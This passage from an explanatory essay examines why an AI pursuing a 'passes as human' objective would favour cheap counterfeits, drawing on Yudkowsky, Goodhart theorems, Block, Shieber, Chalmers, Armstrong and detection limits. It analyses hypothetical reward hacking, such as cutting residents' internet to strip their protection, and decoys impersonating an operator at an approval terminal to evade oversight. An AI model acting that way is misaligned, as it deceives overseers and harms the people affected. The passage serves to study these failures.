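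The example assumes that each additional human is worth as much to the AI as the first, and that the resources needed to make one of each type stay constant. If the counterfeits that were easiest to make required more resources as their number grew, the AI would eventually switch to another type, and it might end up with a mixture of humans and counterfeits.

### How the pressure depends on the job

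If an AI serves whoever passes the test and its score depends on how satisfied they are, it has an incentive to add beings that pass and are easy to please.

In his 2006 debate with Yudkowsky, Hibbard listed conditions meant to prevent such problems. The AI would count dead people as maximally unhappy, so it would gain nothing by killing unhappy ones. It would combine people's happiness by averaging or a similar method, so it wouldn't gain just by adding more people. Yudkowsky compared these additions to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

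Averaging removes the reward for numbers alone, but the AI can still raise its score by adding counterfeits. Suppose 10,000 people have an average satisfaction of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The AI adds 90,000 programs that pass the test and are always fully satisfied. The average rises to 0.97, although no human is better off. At 0.01 units each, the programs use 900 units, as much as nine people need. Even if the AI took those units from nine people and counted them as dead with a satisfaction of 0, the average would still be about 0.97. Hibbard also wanted unhappiness to weigh more than happiness, but each death would have to count as about −3,000 on this scale to cancel the gain.

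The mistake Hibbard admitted in 2012 follows from the same incentive. Even if the definition excluded every counterfeit, an AI that couldn't add easily satisfied beings could still try to make existing humans easier to satisfy.

A ban on harming whoever passes has the opposite effect, because the AI may benefit when a real human fails. Suppose the AI wants to use land where people live, and the ban protects anyone who can pass a chat test. If the AI cuts the residents' internet connection, they can't answer the judge and they lose their protection. This doesn't require building counterfeits, so it doesn't matter how hard they are to build. The AI would have no reason to do this if the ban never interfered with its other goals.

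The designers could extend the protection to anyone who has ever passed. The AI might then try to prevent people from taking the test, and newborns would still have no protection. The designers could instead forbid the AI to change anyone's result, but that requires judging what the result would have been without the AI's action, and whether an ordinary act such as letting a patient fall asleep counts as changing it.

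### Attempts to repair the objective

Yudkowsky considers several repairs to an AI's objective using the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. The AI is supposed to fill a cauldron with four buckets of water, but its objective rewards every additional bucket, so it floods the building. The obvious repair is to give it a score of 1 if the cauldron contains at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. Extra water then adds nothing to the score, but the AI still tries to make success as likely as possible. It may keep refilling the cauldron and build helpers in case something goes wrong, because this raises the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

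In the budget example, a yes-or-no objective could require that at least 10,000 things pass the test at the end of the year. The AI's budget covers exactly 10,000 humans. Even if each had a one-in-a-million chance of dying that year, the chance that all survived would be about 99 per cent. With 200 units, the AI could instead make 20,000 programs, and it would still meet the goal if half of them were lost. An AI that maximizes its probability of success would therefore still choose the programs.

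The designers could instead tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of success. Both plans are then acceptable, so the outcome depends on how the AI searches for plans. Yudkowsky points out that part of the search may still favour extremes, for instance by looking for plans that take up the least disk space. Here, a planner that first tries options that need few resources would find the plan with programs long before the plan with humans. An AI that accepts anything good enough might also build a second AI that maximizes, since that is one way to get an acceptable result.

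Designers are most likely to try to fix this by adding conditions one at a time. In Yudkowsky's story, they forbid the AI to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it builds small agents that build further agents, and these flood the building. He calls this the nearest unblocked strategy. When the designers exclude the AI's best option, it chooses the best remaining one, which may be just as unwelcome.

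In the budget example, adding conditions one at a time may raise the minimum resources needed to make a counterfeit from 10 units to 40 and then to 90. The AI makes fewer counterfeits each time, but it makes no humans until a counterfeit requires more than 100 units. The designers may believe they are making steady progress, even though the earlier conditions don't change the AI's choice to make counterfeits. Conditions on a thing's origin are a partial exception, because an AI can't change where something came from by using more resources.

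Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most recorded cases of AI systems exploiting a flawed objective have so far been harmless, and that developers can usually fix them by changing the objective. They expect such exploitation to become more dangerous as systems become more capable.

Marklund and colleagues argue that a robot with random controls will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with virtually any fixed objective based on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A designer who answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions about what counts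 as human supplies at most 1,000 bits of information, however cleverly the system learns from the answers.

Under the same conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. In the budget example, an AI that couldn't make a passing counterfeit for less than 100 units would choose humans. But this limit no longer helps when the test is a short conversation, because GPT-4.5 has already beaten real people in five-minute tests and talking to a language model costs far less than supporting a person.

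Another way to weaken the optimization is to penalize large changes to the world. When Yudkowsky discussed this idea, he knew of no formula that captured it. Such a penalty would apply to filling a galaxy with mannequins, but it might miss important counterfeits that change little, such as a single program that impersonates the operator at an approval terminal.

### When selecting for a high score stops working

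The problem also has a statistical version that involves only selection, with no AI building anything. Let V be how human something is, in the respects the test's author cares about, and let X be the test's error, so that the score is U = V + X. Suppose someone selects everything that scores at least t, and keeps raising t. Whether this continues to select for V depends on how quickly values of V and X become rarer as they increase.

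Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove results for both cases. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Incomes and earthquake sizes, for example, commonly include a few enormous values.

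Suppose V and X are independent, V has a finite average, and X has a slightly stronger form of heavy tail. Suppose also that large values of V become rare sufficiently faster than large values of X. Then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

In other words, the things with the highest scores are eventually no more human, on average, than things chosen at random. If the probability of extreme errors instead falls faster than any exponential function, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected things grows without limit as selection gets stricter, despite the error.

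An invented example shows why. Suppose the chance that V exceeds v is 1 in 2ᵛ, and the chance that X exceeds x is 1 in x². The table compares getting a high score entirely through V with getting it entirely through X.

| Score | Chance of exceeding it through V alone | Chance of exceeding it through X alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 25 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 400 |

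At a score of 5, the two explanations are about equally likely. At 10, error is about ten times as likely as the other explanation, and at 20 it is about 2,600 times as likely. A designer who had checked the test only on things that score around 5 would not expect this.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to most tests in this field. If the score is the percentage of judges who say "human", it can't exceed 100, so the error can't be arbitrarily large. Kwa and colleagues recommend scores with an upper limit for this reason. But a limit allows counterfeits and humans to tie for the top score, and an AI that has to spend resources on what it makes will then choose whichever takes fewer. The theorem also assumes independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate. This assumption is especially unlikely to hold for an AI that saves resources by leaving out whatever the test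 doesn't check.

They also examined a safeguard that developers use when training language models on human ratings. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ratings, and the language model is trained to earn high predicted ratings, or rewards. The safeguard is a penalty for drifting too far from the language model's original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. If the reward is heavy-tailed, some versions of the language model earn an enormous average reward while staying almost as close as one likes to the original. An answer with a reward of a million, given once in 100,000 replies, adds 10 to the average while leaving nearly all other replies unchanged. The proof shows that such versions exist, but not that training would find them.

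Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two real reward models, one small and one medium-sized, have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, scored 16,000 pieces of text from a chat model with the larger one, and searched for strings that the larger one rated unusually highly. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although those for the larger model on random strings were ambiguous. This suggests that the models' errors are light-tailed too, but these models rate the quality of text, and a model trained to recognize humans could have different errors.

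Other experiments found that harder optimization can do damage in practice. Kwa and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which a language model's true performance started to fall once pursuing a flawed reward had moved it too far from its original behaviour. In 2016, an AI trained on a racing video game scored highly without completing the course.

### Things built to pass

A good test result is also weaker evidence when someone built the system to pass the test. Suppose a program written to plan delivery routes holds a convincing conversation about its childhood. Nobody trained it for this, so it would be reasonable to suspect that it had something like a human mind. The same conversation with a chatbot designed to imitate people would be much less surprising.

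Suppose that something with a human mind passes the test 90 per cent of the time. A route planner without such a mind passes once in 10,000 attempts, and a purpose-built chatbot without one passes 60 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the route planner has a human mind by 9,000, but multiplies the odds for the chatbot by only 1.5. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 before the test, they become 9 to 1 for the route planner and 1.5 to 1,000 for the chatbot.

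In Jones and Bergen's experiment, for example, the persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without giving the model a childhood, a body or any new mental capacity.

Passing a chat test is more informative for a brain emulation than for a system optimized to pass. The emulation's builders try to copy a brain accurately, not to convince the judges, and a badly flawed copy would be unlikely to converse well. A pass is therefore some evidence that the copying worked. Interpreting a score requires knowing how the system was made, which a purely behavioural test leaves out.

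Testers can restore some of the lost evidence by varying their questions and keeping them secret. A machine that has prepared only for conversation might fail when a judge unexpectedly asks it to plan a journey or learn a new game. These precautions help a recognizer sort things that other people have built, but they help less when the test is part of an AI's objective, because the AI can learn something about the test from every score it receives.

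### Learned concepts and generated faces

Critics of Yudkowsky's argument reply that machine learning has learned complicated concepts much better than he expected. In *Magical Categories* he compared Hibbard's plan to training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of chess moves and expecting it to generate winning ones. Neural networks have since learned to judge positions in chess and Go from the results of games, although the strongest systems also search through possible moves. Image generators produce convincing faces with all the right features, though nobody could write down a complete rule for what a face looks like. Perhaps a network could learn "human" equally well, including the features that a short list of conditions would omit.

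Defenders of the argument answer that an image generator produces typical faces, while an optimizer looks for the highest score. A search for the image that a face-recognizing network scores highest may turn up a strange pattern that no person would call a face. The network can be accurate on almost every photograph and still be wrong about that image, because nothing like it appeared in its training data.

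The critics can reply that nobody has to build an AI that maximizes such a score. It could produce plans the way an image generator produces pictures, by drawing on what is typical and favouring examples that fit the request, which would keep it away from the strange extremes. The defenders expect this method to work less well for plans than for pictures, because the most useful plans may be unlike anything in the training data. They also doubt that people could judge such plans reliably, since a plan can lead to a result that only looks good.

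How much to worry also depends on how large an error the argument requires. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the claim that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong goal leads to a worthless result. He says this doesn't conclusively show that a goal has to be exactly right, and that supporters of the claim need to explain when and why pursuing the wrong goal leads to bad results by the standard of the right one. He also observes that people's values differ, so if any small difference were fatal, most humans would be as dangerous to one another as a misaligned AI, given enough power. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues provide part of the explanation Carlsmith asks for, but only for errors that meet their assumptions.

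Staying close to typical examples limits an AI less when it applies a definition of "human" than when it chooses plans. To cure a disease, an AI may need a plan that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't need a new kind of patient. The designers could therefore have it reject anything that differs too much from the people in its training data, however high the score. This would exclude microscopic mannequins and many other strange counterfeits. But it would also exclude people with unusual bodies or minds, and it would still admit a counterfeit that resembled an ordinary person in every feature the network measured.

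## How cheap, hollow or short-lived a passing entity can be

An optimizer may prefer counterfeits to people, but it can only make counterfeits that are physically possible. The simplest machine that could pass a conversation test would have every reply stored in advance and do no thinking. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to show that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence.

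### Block's lookup machine

Block attacks the strongest behavioural definition he can construct. Human judges are gullible and sometimes prejudiced, so he leaves them out and assumes we can specify exactly which replies are sensible. Intelligence would then be the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. A paralysed person still has this capacity, and so does a clever person who pretends to be stupid.

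Block imagines a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation with a judge by looking up stored replies. A typist can produce only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Programmers list them all and keep those in which the second speaker always makes sense. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with A and prints its next sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, it finds one that begins with A, B and C, and so on.

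The machine would pass any test of up to an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.

### The argument from size

Block knew that his machine would be enormous. He estimated that an hour's test might involve 100 sentences, each with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He argued that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But the designer of an AI's goal has to consider whether the AI could actually build such a machine.

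English text is predictable, so each additional character carries only about one bit of information and roughly doubles the number of likely texts. A judge who types 1,000 characters can therefore produce about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ likely inputs, or roughly 10³⁰¹. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If every atom stored a complete reply, the table would still cover only one input in 10²²¹. The likely inputs outnumber the atoms after about 266 characters, or roughly 53 words.

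In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) allowed the machine far more storage, supposing that it could keep one bit in each of the smallest regions of space that known physics permits, throughout the accessible universe. That gives fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits, which a judge would exhaust with about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. If the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the judge would still need only about 4,000 characters.

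A machine this large would also need time to fetch its replies, because no signal travels faster than light. Shieber (2014) calculates in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* that this delay shortens the longest test the machine could pass from about 37 seconds to 27. A machine with a radius of one mile and a storage density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre could pass only tests shorter than six seconds.

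A smaller table might still pass if it happened to contain answers to the judge's questions. Shieber deals with this by treating the test as an interactive proof, in which someone establishes a claim by asking random questions until a lucky run of correct answers becomes extremely unlikely. If a machine can respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing so in more than three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−k/16). That bound is about one in 500 for 100 conversations and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

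A machine that reliably passes long, unrestricted tests must therefore compute its answers. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which did about as well as real people in Jones and Bergen's test, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. A lookup table of that size is only big enough to hold a one-bit reply to every likely input of up to about 43 characters, or eight or nine words, so the model can't be looking up whole conversations.

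Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes a common view of what a compact program might have that a huge lookup table lacks. To explain how the compact program could hold a conversation, one would have to suppose that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. If this also made the program conscious, then it and the table could behave identically and only the program would be conscious. Aaronson finds the idea interesting but declines to take a position on it.

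### How cheap a working program can be

The size argument rules out lookup tables, but it doesn't show that a passing program needs many resources. Turing guessed in 1950 that about 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes) of storage would be enough for a machine to do well in a five-minute game. Llama needs several thousand times as much, but one copy can talk to many people, and nobody has to feed or raise it. A counterfeit has to compute its answers, so it needs at least the resources of the least demanding adequate program, which may be far less than a human life requires.

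If a test is predictable, even a lookup table of replies becomes a practical way to pass it. Suppose a judge asks five questions, each from a known list of 20. A table covering every possible sequence of questions so far would need about 3.4 million replies, which would fit on a phone at 100 characters each. In *The flawed Turing test* (2013), Stuart Armstrong compares preparing for such a test to pupils spending three years studying only what a school inspector is expected to ask.

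Follow-up questions make the table grow again, because the right reply can depend on what was asked before. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested asking whether a big toe is heavier than a jumbo jet, then whether a symphony is heavier than a sonnet, and then which of the two questions was more metaphorical. A designer who has prepared replies to a million separate questions would need a trillion to cover every pair.

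Block suggested that a smaller machine could combine a few stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It wouldn't have to reply perfectly, because real people misread questions, get bored and complain about the test. A machine can pass by imitating someone who isn't trying very hard. To exclude it, judges must expect more of everyone, including people who are tired or inattentive.

### Experience, a life and values

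A program that computes its answers can still lack something the test's author cared about. It might have no conscious experience. It might have no life outside the conversation, with no home, no past and nothing to do tomorrow. It might also have no values of its own and only express the preferences its role calls for.

Shieber's comparison helps decide which of these a conversation can establish. If Peter coughs and stays in bed to avoid school, we can say he is only pretending to be ill, because an illness has a hidden cause that can be absent. But if Pietro has talked for an hour in perfect Italian, we can't sensibly say he is only pretending to be fluent, because talking like that is what fluency is.

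A machine that keeps up a good conversation on any topic can converse, whatever else is true of it. But it can also talk as if it had experience, a life and values without having them, for example by describing a childhood it never had.

A longer conversation is a better test of a machine's claims about its life and values than of its claims to have experiences. A machine that invents a life must keep its story consistent, which gets harder as the story grows, and a judge can sometimes compare the story with outside records. The judge can also see whether the machine sticks to its stated preferences when acting on them means giving something up. There is no comparable check for experience, because a machine without it could give the same replies as one that had it.

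### Block's case for looking inside

Block concluded from his lookup machine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processes that produce it, a view he called psychologism. The processes needn't resemble ours. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and behave just as we do, although their minds work differently. Refusing to call them intelligent, he wrote, would be "crude human chauvinism". The machine fails because its processing is too simple, but Block admitted that he couldn't say exactly how much "richness" intelligence requires.

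One reply, which Dennett suggested to Block, is to add the condition that the entity must answer sensibly without using resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answered that this concedes his point, because the condition concerns inner processing. He also thought that human brains might only postpone exponential growth long enough to be useful, in which case a strict version of the condition would exclude humans.

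Shieber accepts that Block's lookup-table machine is logically possible, but argues that behaviour can rule it out, because no machine in our universe is big enough to pass a long test by memorizing. Anything that passes must be using some other method. This answers the objection about tables, though Shieber says that some other argument against the test might still succeed.

Two further replies question whether the lookup machine shows what Block thought. Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, reveals its lack of intelligence. If so, a better behavioural test could expose it. Drew McDermott points out in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) that an automatic procedure, rather than human authors, could produce the table by working out all the replies of a computer model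 of a mind in advance. Anyone who thinks the model has mental states can't simply assume that the table has none.

Block also described devices to which the size argument doesn't apply. One is a robot with a computer that holds a description of your psychological mechanisms. The robot uses the description to work out what you would say, then says it. Block then replaces the computer with a tiny man who reads only Chinese and has a manual describing your mind. Someone asks for your favourite philosopher, and the man deduces that you would make the sound "Heraclitus". He understands neither the question nor the answer. Block thought that such a robot might simulate your thoughts without thinking them.

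This would count against emulations, which also work from a description of a brain. But according to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that the passage went too far. Block had also written in a note that some systems of this general kind are intelligent, depending on the causal relations among their inner states.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a system has the same experiences as a conscious system if the causal relations among their parts match at a fine enough level. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. For a human brain, a close enough match might mean that every neuron has a counterpart that responds to its neighbours in the same way and at the same moment.

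Suppose the principle is false, and a silicon copy of your brain would have no experience. If surgeons turned you into that copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job, your experience would have to disappear along the way. If it disappeared suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between full experience and none, which Chalmers finds implausible. If it faded, at some stage you would see only a dull trace of red. But because each chip does exactly what the neuron did, you would still say, and apparently believe, that the red was vivid. You would be thinking clearly but completely wrong about your own experience. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely too, so he concludes that the silicon copy would be conscious.

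A second version covers the possibility that the copy's experiences differ from yours. Surgeons install a silicon duplicate of part of your brain next to the original, with a switch between them. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth might change your experience of a tomato from red to blue and back. You would notice nothing, because the processes by which you notice changes would run just as if the switch had not been flipped.

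The main objection is that the experiment guarantees you would not notice losing the experience. The chips by definition do whatever the neurons did, so you would report vivid red whether or not you still experienced it, and your report is no evidence that you do. Chalmers must assume that a clear-thinking person could not be so badly mistaken, and critics reply that this strange surgery might be the exception.

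Critics also doubt that a chip could do everything a neuron does, since a living cell's metabolism may be part of what it does. Andreas Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers's principle could be true even if the laws of nature allow only materials like neurons to have the required organization. In that case the principle would never apply to silicon.

Chalmers's principle, even if correct, doesn't settle whether a chatbot has experience, because a language model may produce the same sentences as a person without anything like the same organization. A hollow counterfeit is therefore most likely to pass a test based on conversation. It is less likely to pass one that tracks its behaviour over months, and least likely to pass one that compares its organization with a human brain's.

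| What the test checks | Experience | A life outside the test | Values of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short chat | Unchecked | A brief story is enough | Stated preferences are enough |
| A long, unrestricted conversation | Unchecked | The story must stay consistent | Stated preferences must stay consistent |
| Actions over several months | Unchecked | The entity must keep up a life, or the appearance of one | Preferences must guide costly choices |
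| Neuron-level match with a person | Present, if Chalmers is right | Depends on where and when the entity runs | Present, if they depend on the brain's organization |

The last test is also the hardest to carry out, because it requires detailed knowledge of both the brain and the candidate, which nobody can get by asking questions.

### Entities that exist only under test

An accurate emulation of a person can still be a decoy. For example, an AI that needs its operator's approval could emulate her only while the approval terminal is waiting for an answer. The emulation may have experience and values during that time, but it sees only what the AI shows it.

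Running an entity only during tests also saves resources. If everyone must take a one-hour test each year, a single program can play 8,760 people in turn, one for each hour of the year, and an AI that counted passes would record 8,760 humans. The program only has to keep notes on what each character has said.

A decoy can pass without being able to converse. Block describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Similarly, an empty device could forward the judge's questions to a real person and return her answers. Shieber notes that interactive proofs in general become weaker when one participant takes part in several at once. In what cryptographers call the "mafia fraud", an impostor passes as someone else by relaying messages between that person and whoever is checking the identity.

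Examiners could test all the candidates at the same time and cut off their outside communications. One person could then no longer answer for a thousand devices, and each character would need its own running program. Decoys would take more resources to run, but they could still exist only during the test.

### Siren worlds

Armstrong describes the general problem in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagines a malicious superintelligent AI confined to designing possible futures, which human inspectors approve or reject. The AI must do this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of futures. It designs a "siren world", which looks irresistible to the inspectors but hides terrible suffering in places they will never examine. The AI has plenty of room to hide things because a future is vastly more complicated than any inspection of it.

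If siren worlds are possible, a search through all possible futures will include them, even without a malicious AI. Hiding misery takes extra work, so good futures might outnumber them. But Armstrong points out that the search selects for whatever impresses the inspectors most, which he calls a "marketing world". This puts good futures at a disadvantage, because people who are actually happy don't spend their days proving it to a possible observer.

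His clearest example involves two superintelligences. One looks after happy people who do as they please. The other controls humanlike puppets so well that inspectors can't detect the control. If both want the highest score on the inspectors' scale, the second has the advantage, because it can make every puppet do exactly what the scale rewards. Puppets have the same advantage over real people on a test for being human, because their controller can direct everything they do towards seeming human, while real people have other things to do.

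Armstrong's remedy is to limit the search. Inspectors could set a standard for acceptable futures, then choose at random among those that meet it or take the first one they find. They could also consider only the futures that follow from 25 important yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million. Such a small set is unlikely to contain a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that optimizes for the inspection. However, Armstrong guesses that a thousand random futures would include hardly any good ones, and that finding good ones might take a trillion.

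Choosing at random works only if fakes are rare among the acceptable options. Armstrong expects them to be rare among futures, because a marketing world has to meet very specific requirements. They are less likely to be rare among entities that pass a chat test, since a single page of instructions was enough for GPT-4.5 to pass.

### Random, long and unannounced tests

An unannounced test should catch an entity that runs only at scheduled times. A decoy that is active for one hour a day fails 23 times out of 24 if the examiner demands an immediate answer at a random moment. But a program that starts whenever a question arrives will be ready at any hour. To find out whether it exists between questions, the examiner must observe it without asking anything, which would amount to constant surveillance if done to everyone.

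The examiner could instead change something in the entity's surroundings, such as a poster in its street, and ask about it a week later. A person who never looked at the poster would fail this test, but a decoy with a camera could pass by searching its recording when asked.

Surprise tests also fail real people. Someone who sleeps eight hours a day will miss a third of calls made at random times. Allowing twelve hours for an answer solves this, but it also gives the AI twelve hours to prepare a decoy.

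If the length of the test is random, a lookup machine's programmers can't know how much to store. Block replied that people have limits too, since few could pass a test lasting 90 years. This dispute is unimportant in practice, because the table for even a one-minute test would be too large. Longer tests are more useful against programs that lose track of what they have said. One commenter on Armstrong's school example proposed questioning a machine for half an hour and then returning to the first topic, although a person might have forgotten it too. The same discussion includes proposals for tests of six months or more, and for cutting a machine off from the internet and later asking it to learn ideas that had appeared since.

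These tests take a great deal of human time. Testing each of eight billion people for one hour would occupy four million judges for a year, at 2,000 hours each. A six-month test with an hour of questions a day would need about 720 million judges, almost a tenth of humanity. AI judges would save human time, but someone would have to make sure that they weren't helping the decoys.

Who asks the questions also matters. Shieber observes that a judge can arrange a "cooked demo" by asking only what the machine can handle, and that the transcript will look convincing to everyone else. Such a transcript is therefore weak evidence for anyone who didn't choose the questions. The judge in Turing's game wants to know the truth, but an AI that benefits whenever an entity passes has a reason to ask easy questions. So someone else must choose the questions and keep them secret from the AI, and the designers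 must prevent the AI from replacing that person with a decoy.

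## Whether every behavioural test admits capable AI systems

Secret questions, random timing and greater length all make a behavioural test harder to pass. The argument that no such test can keep out every capable AI system has two premises. The first is that a behavioural test measures only what an entity does, so two entities that behave alike in every situation the test can create must pass it equally often. The second is that a sufficiently capable AI system can learn to behave like a human. If both premises are true, any behavioural test that admits humans also admits some AI systems.

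The premise about tests follows from the definition of a behavioural test, but the premise about AI is a prediction, and it doesn't specify how closely an AI's behaviour has to match a human's.

### The best possible judge

Suppose an entity is equally likely to be a human or a machine, and a judge sees a transcript s of its behaviour. Let h(s) be the probability that a human produces s, and m(s) the probability that a machine does. The judge says "machine" whenever s belongs to some set E. If H(E) and M(E) are the chances that a human's or a machine's transcript falls in E, the judge is right with probability

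½M(E) + ½(1 − H(E)) = ½ + ½(M(E) − H(E)).

The largest possible gap between M(E) and H(E) is the total variation distance between the two sources, or TV. It is 0 if both produce each transcript equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. No judge, however intelligent, can do better from the transcript alone than to say "machine" exactly when m(s) is greater than h(s), which is right with probability ½ + TV/2.

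Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the share of humans a test wrongly rejects and the share of machines it wrongly admits must add up to at least 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between human and machine outputs. If TV is 0.1, a test that rejects 95 per cent of machines must also reject at least 85 per cent of humans.

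Suppose that, for one of French's questions about invented names, 55 per cent of humans and 45 per cent of machines agree that "Flugly" suits a teddy bear. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, so a judge who hears one answer is right 55 per cent of the time. A judge who asks many such questions can say "human" if most of the answers are typically human.

| Independent questions | Judge's accuracy |
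|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 270 | 95% |
| 540 | 99% |

Over n questions, humans give 0.55n typically human answers on average and machines give 0.45n. The dividing line is 0.05n from each average, while the standard deviation of each group's count is about 0.5√n, so the two groups overlap less as n grows. If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine answers to one question falls by half, the judge needs four times as many questions for the same accuracy. At a TV of 0.01, 95 per cent accuracy takes about 27,000 questions.

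Asking one person about "Flugly" 270 times reveals only one opinion, so the judge needs 270 different questions whose answers do not predict one another.

How quickly evidence accumulates also depends on how machine replies differ from human ones. Suppose one machine reply in ten contains something no human would write. TV is again 0.1, but a judge who watches for this reaches 95 per cent accuracy after only 22 replies.

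A judge who chooses the questions can also look for the ones where humans and machines differ most. An AI system is inseparable from humans only if it keeps TV close to zero for every line of questioning, which is a much stronger condition than being able to write a humanlike paragraph.

### Limits on detecting machine-written text

Researchers have applied this mathematics mainly to detectors that read text they did not prompt. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) prove a limit on a detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5, and no detector can exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of machine and human text. At a TV of 0.1, the limit is about 0.6. Catching 90 per cent of machine texts while wrongly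 flagging 1 per cent of human texts is possible only if TV is at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models have a smaller total variation distance from human text. They estimated this distance for four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that it fell as the models grew. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the model's vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. Grouping hides differences within each group, so the true distances could be much larger.

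*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) supports the same conclusion with the inequality TV ≤ √(½D), where D is the KL divergence of the model's text from human text. A language model's basic training to predict human text reduces D, which lowers the bound on TV. But D adds up over a text. If each word contributes 0.01, D is 5 for a 500-word essay and the bound is about 1.6. TV can never exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out even a nearly perfect detector.

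Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a detector seldom has to rely on one text. Someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and human and machine text differ at all, the total variation distance between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow, so detection is impossible in principle only if the two sources match exactly.

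Recent experiments support this reply. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) tested machine text that imitated the style of particular people. It evaded all nine detectors when they had one document, but became detectable when they had more. Five documents were enough on blogs, while on the discussion site Reddit the text still evaded detection with 50.

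*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that machine text remains distinctive. The study gave general-purpose AI models single documents, without special training, and asked who had written each one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97 per cent of the fully AI-generated texts and falsely flagged only one of 9,687 English texts by humans. Those rates are possible only if the total variation distance (TV) between the human and AI texts was at least about 0.97, so the two had not converged in these collections as predicted.

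A person who lets a chatbot polish her sentences is still human, though a detector of machine prose may exclude her. Desai and colleagues therefore asked separately who had supplied a text's ideas. When a text had human ideas but AI prose, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as human 99 per cent of the time. Detectors may also treat groups of people unequally. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) mentions a 2023 finding that many detectors falsely flagged non-native English writers more often, but warns against overreacting to it because the dataset was small.

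Those essays and stories averaged 751 words, much longer than most chat messages, and detectors do far worse on short texts. Human judges also fall short of the theoretical limit on telling sources apart. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) notes that two sources may seem indistinguishable only because the observer is limited. For instance, the judges who preferred GPT-4.5 to real people noticed differences but misinterpreted them.

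Collecting more text from each entity can make a test more likely to exclude humans by mistake. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99 per cent of human texts, and a single flagged text is enough to exclude its writer. After 100 independent texts, it will have excluded 63 per cent of humans. *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) describes a test that avoids this by using an imaginary gambler. She starts with £1 and bets on how the score of each new text will compare with that of a random human text. If the source has the same average score as the human texts, her bets are fair, and the chance that she ever reaches £20 is at most 5 per cent. The test declares the source a machine if she reaches £20, however many texts that takes.

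This guarantee protects a person only if her average score matches that of the human sample. Few people write exactly like the average, and the method is designed to detect any difference in averages eventually, so with unlimited text it would exclude almost everyone.

### Associations and bodies

French's questions about subtle associations can raise TV, but they can't block AI in principle, because a machine needs only the right pattern of answers, and its developers can also poll people to find it. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that current models can already detect many individual habits of expression. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 55 per cent of 15,000 anonymous conference reviews from a single text. Reproducing a writer's habits is harder than recognizing them, but a system that recognizes them could help train one to reproduce them.

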